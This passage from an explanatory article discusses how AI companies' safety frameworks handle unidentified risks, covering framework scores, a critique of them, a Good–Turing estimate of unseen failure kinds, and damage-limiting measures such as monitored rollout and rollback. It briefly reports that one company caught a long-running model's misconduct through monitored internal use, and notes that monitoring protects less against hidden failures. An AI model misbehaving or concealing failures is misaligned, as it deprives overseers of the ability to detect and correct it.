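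Nine of the 12 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, scored zero on commitments to look for unknown risks before deployment. Amazon scored 10 per cent, which means that its framework barely acknowledges the subject. NVIDIA and G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 7 per cent each. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall but only 10 per cent on this one, because none of them has written a good commitment to copy.

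Developers did slightly better on looking for new risks after deployment. Meta scored 63 per cent, G42 and Cohere 25 per cent, and everyone else 10 per cent or less.

These scores measure what companies promise in one document, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that practice may be better or worse. OpenAI scored zero for looking for unknown risks before deployment, yet it found its long-running model's misconduct through limited, monitored use inside the company. The assessment also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. Still, outsiders can check whether a company keeps a published commitment, and OpenAI once had a stronger one. An early version of its Preparedness Framework described its risk categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive" and included a dedicated workstream for finding new ones.

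### Allowing for what the list misses

Collman and colleagues thought even this earlier commitment was inadequate. MIRI published their critique, but the views are their own. They compare AI development to walking through a minefield, where people need to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the mines they can't yet detect. They think most frameworks attempt the first, some the second, and almost none the third. OpenAI's plan to identify new categories of risk "as they emerge" helps with detection, but it offers no protection from a danger nobody has identified.

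Collman and colleagues argue that AI developers, unlike mature industries, do not assume that "we have probably missed something important". One of their main examples is Anthropic's policy of March 2025, which promised a compelling case that no threat outside the company's evaluations posed a substantial risk. The policy also left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues accept that a developer may leave out a risk after showing that it is small, but a poor understanding of a risk doesn't show that it is small.

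They want each developer to publish an estimate of total risk, including risk from hazards it has not identified, along with how much remaining risk it is willing to accept. The frameworks they reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and some have since changed considerably. Anthropic has more recently claimed that its threat modelling is sufficient, but that claim does not by itself provide a number.

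Developers can sometimes make a crude estimate of a risk that nobody has thought of. Suppose testers record 200 failures, sort them into kinds, and find that 20 kinds have occurred only once. Under the Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method for unseen species, the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is about 20/200, or 10 per cent. A developer with that result could hardly claim that its list was nearly complete. But the estimate assumes that the next failure will come from the same process as the others, and it does not measure severity. A more capable model with new tools would break that assumption, so the true chance could be much higher.

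Developers can also allow for hazards missing from a list by limiting the damage a failure can do. OpenAI recommends starting with limited access, monitoring closely, and keeping the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version. None of these measures requires naming the hazard beforehand. They worked reasonably well for the long-running model because people could see what it had done and little of the harm was lasting. They would protect much less against a failure that was hidden or that did irreversible harm the first time.
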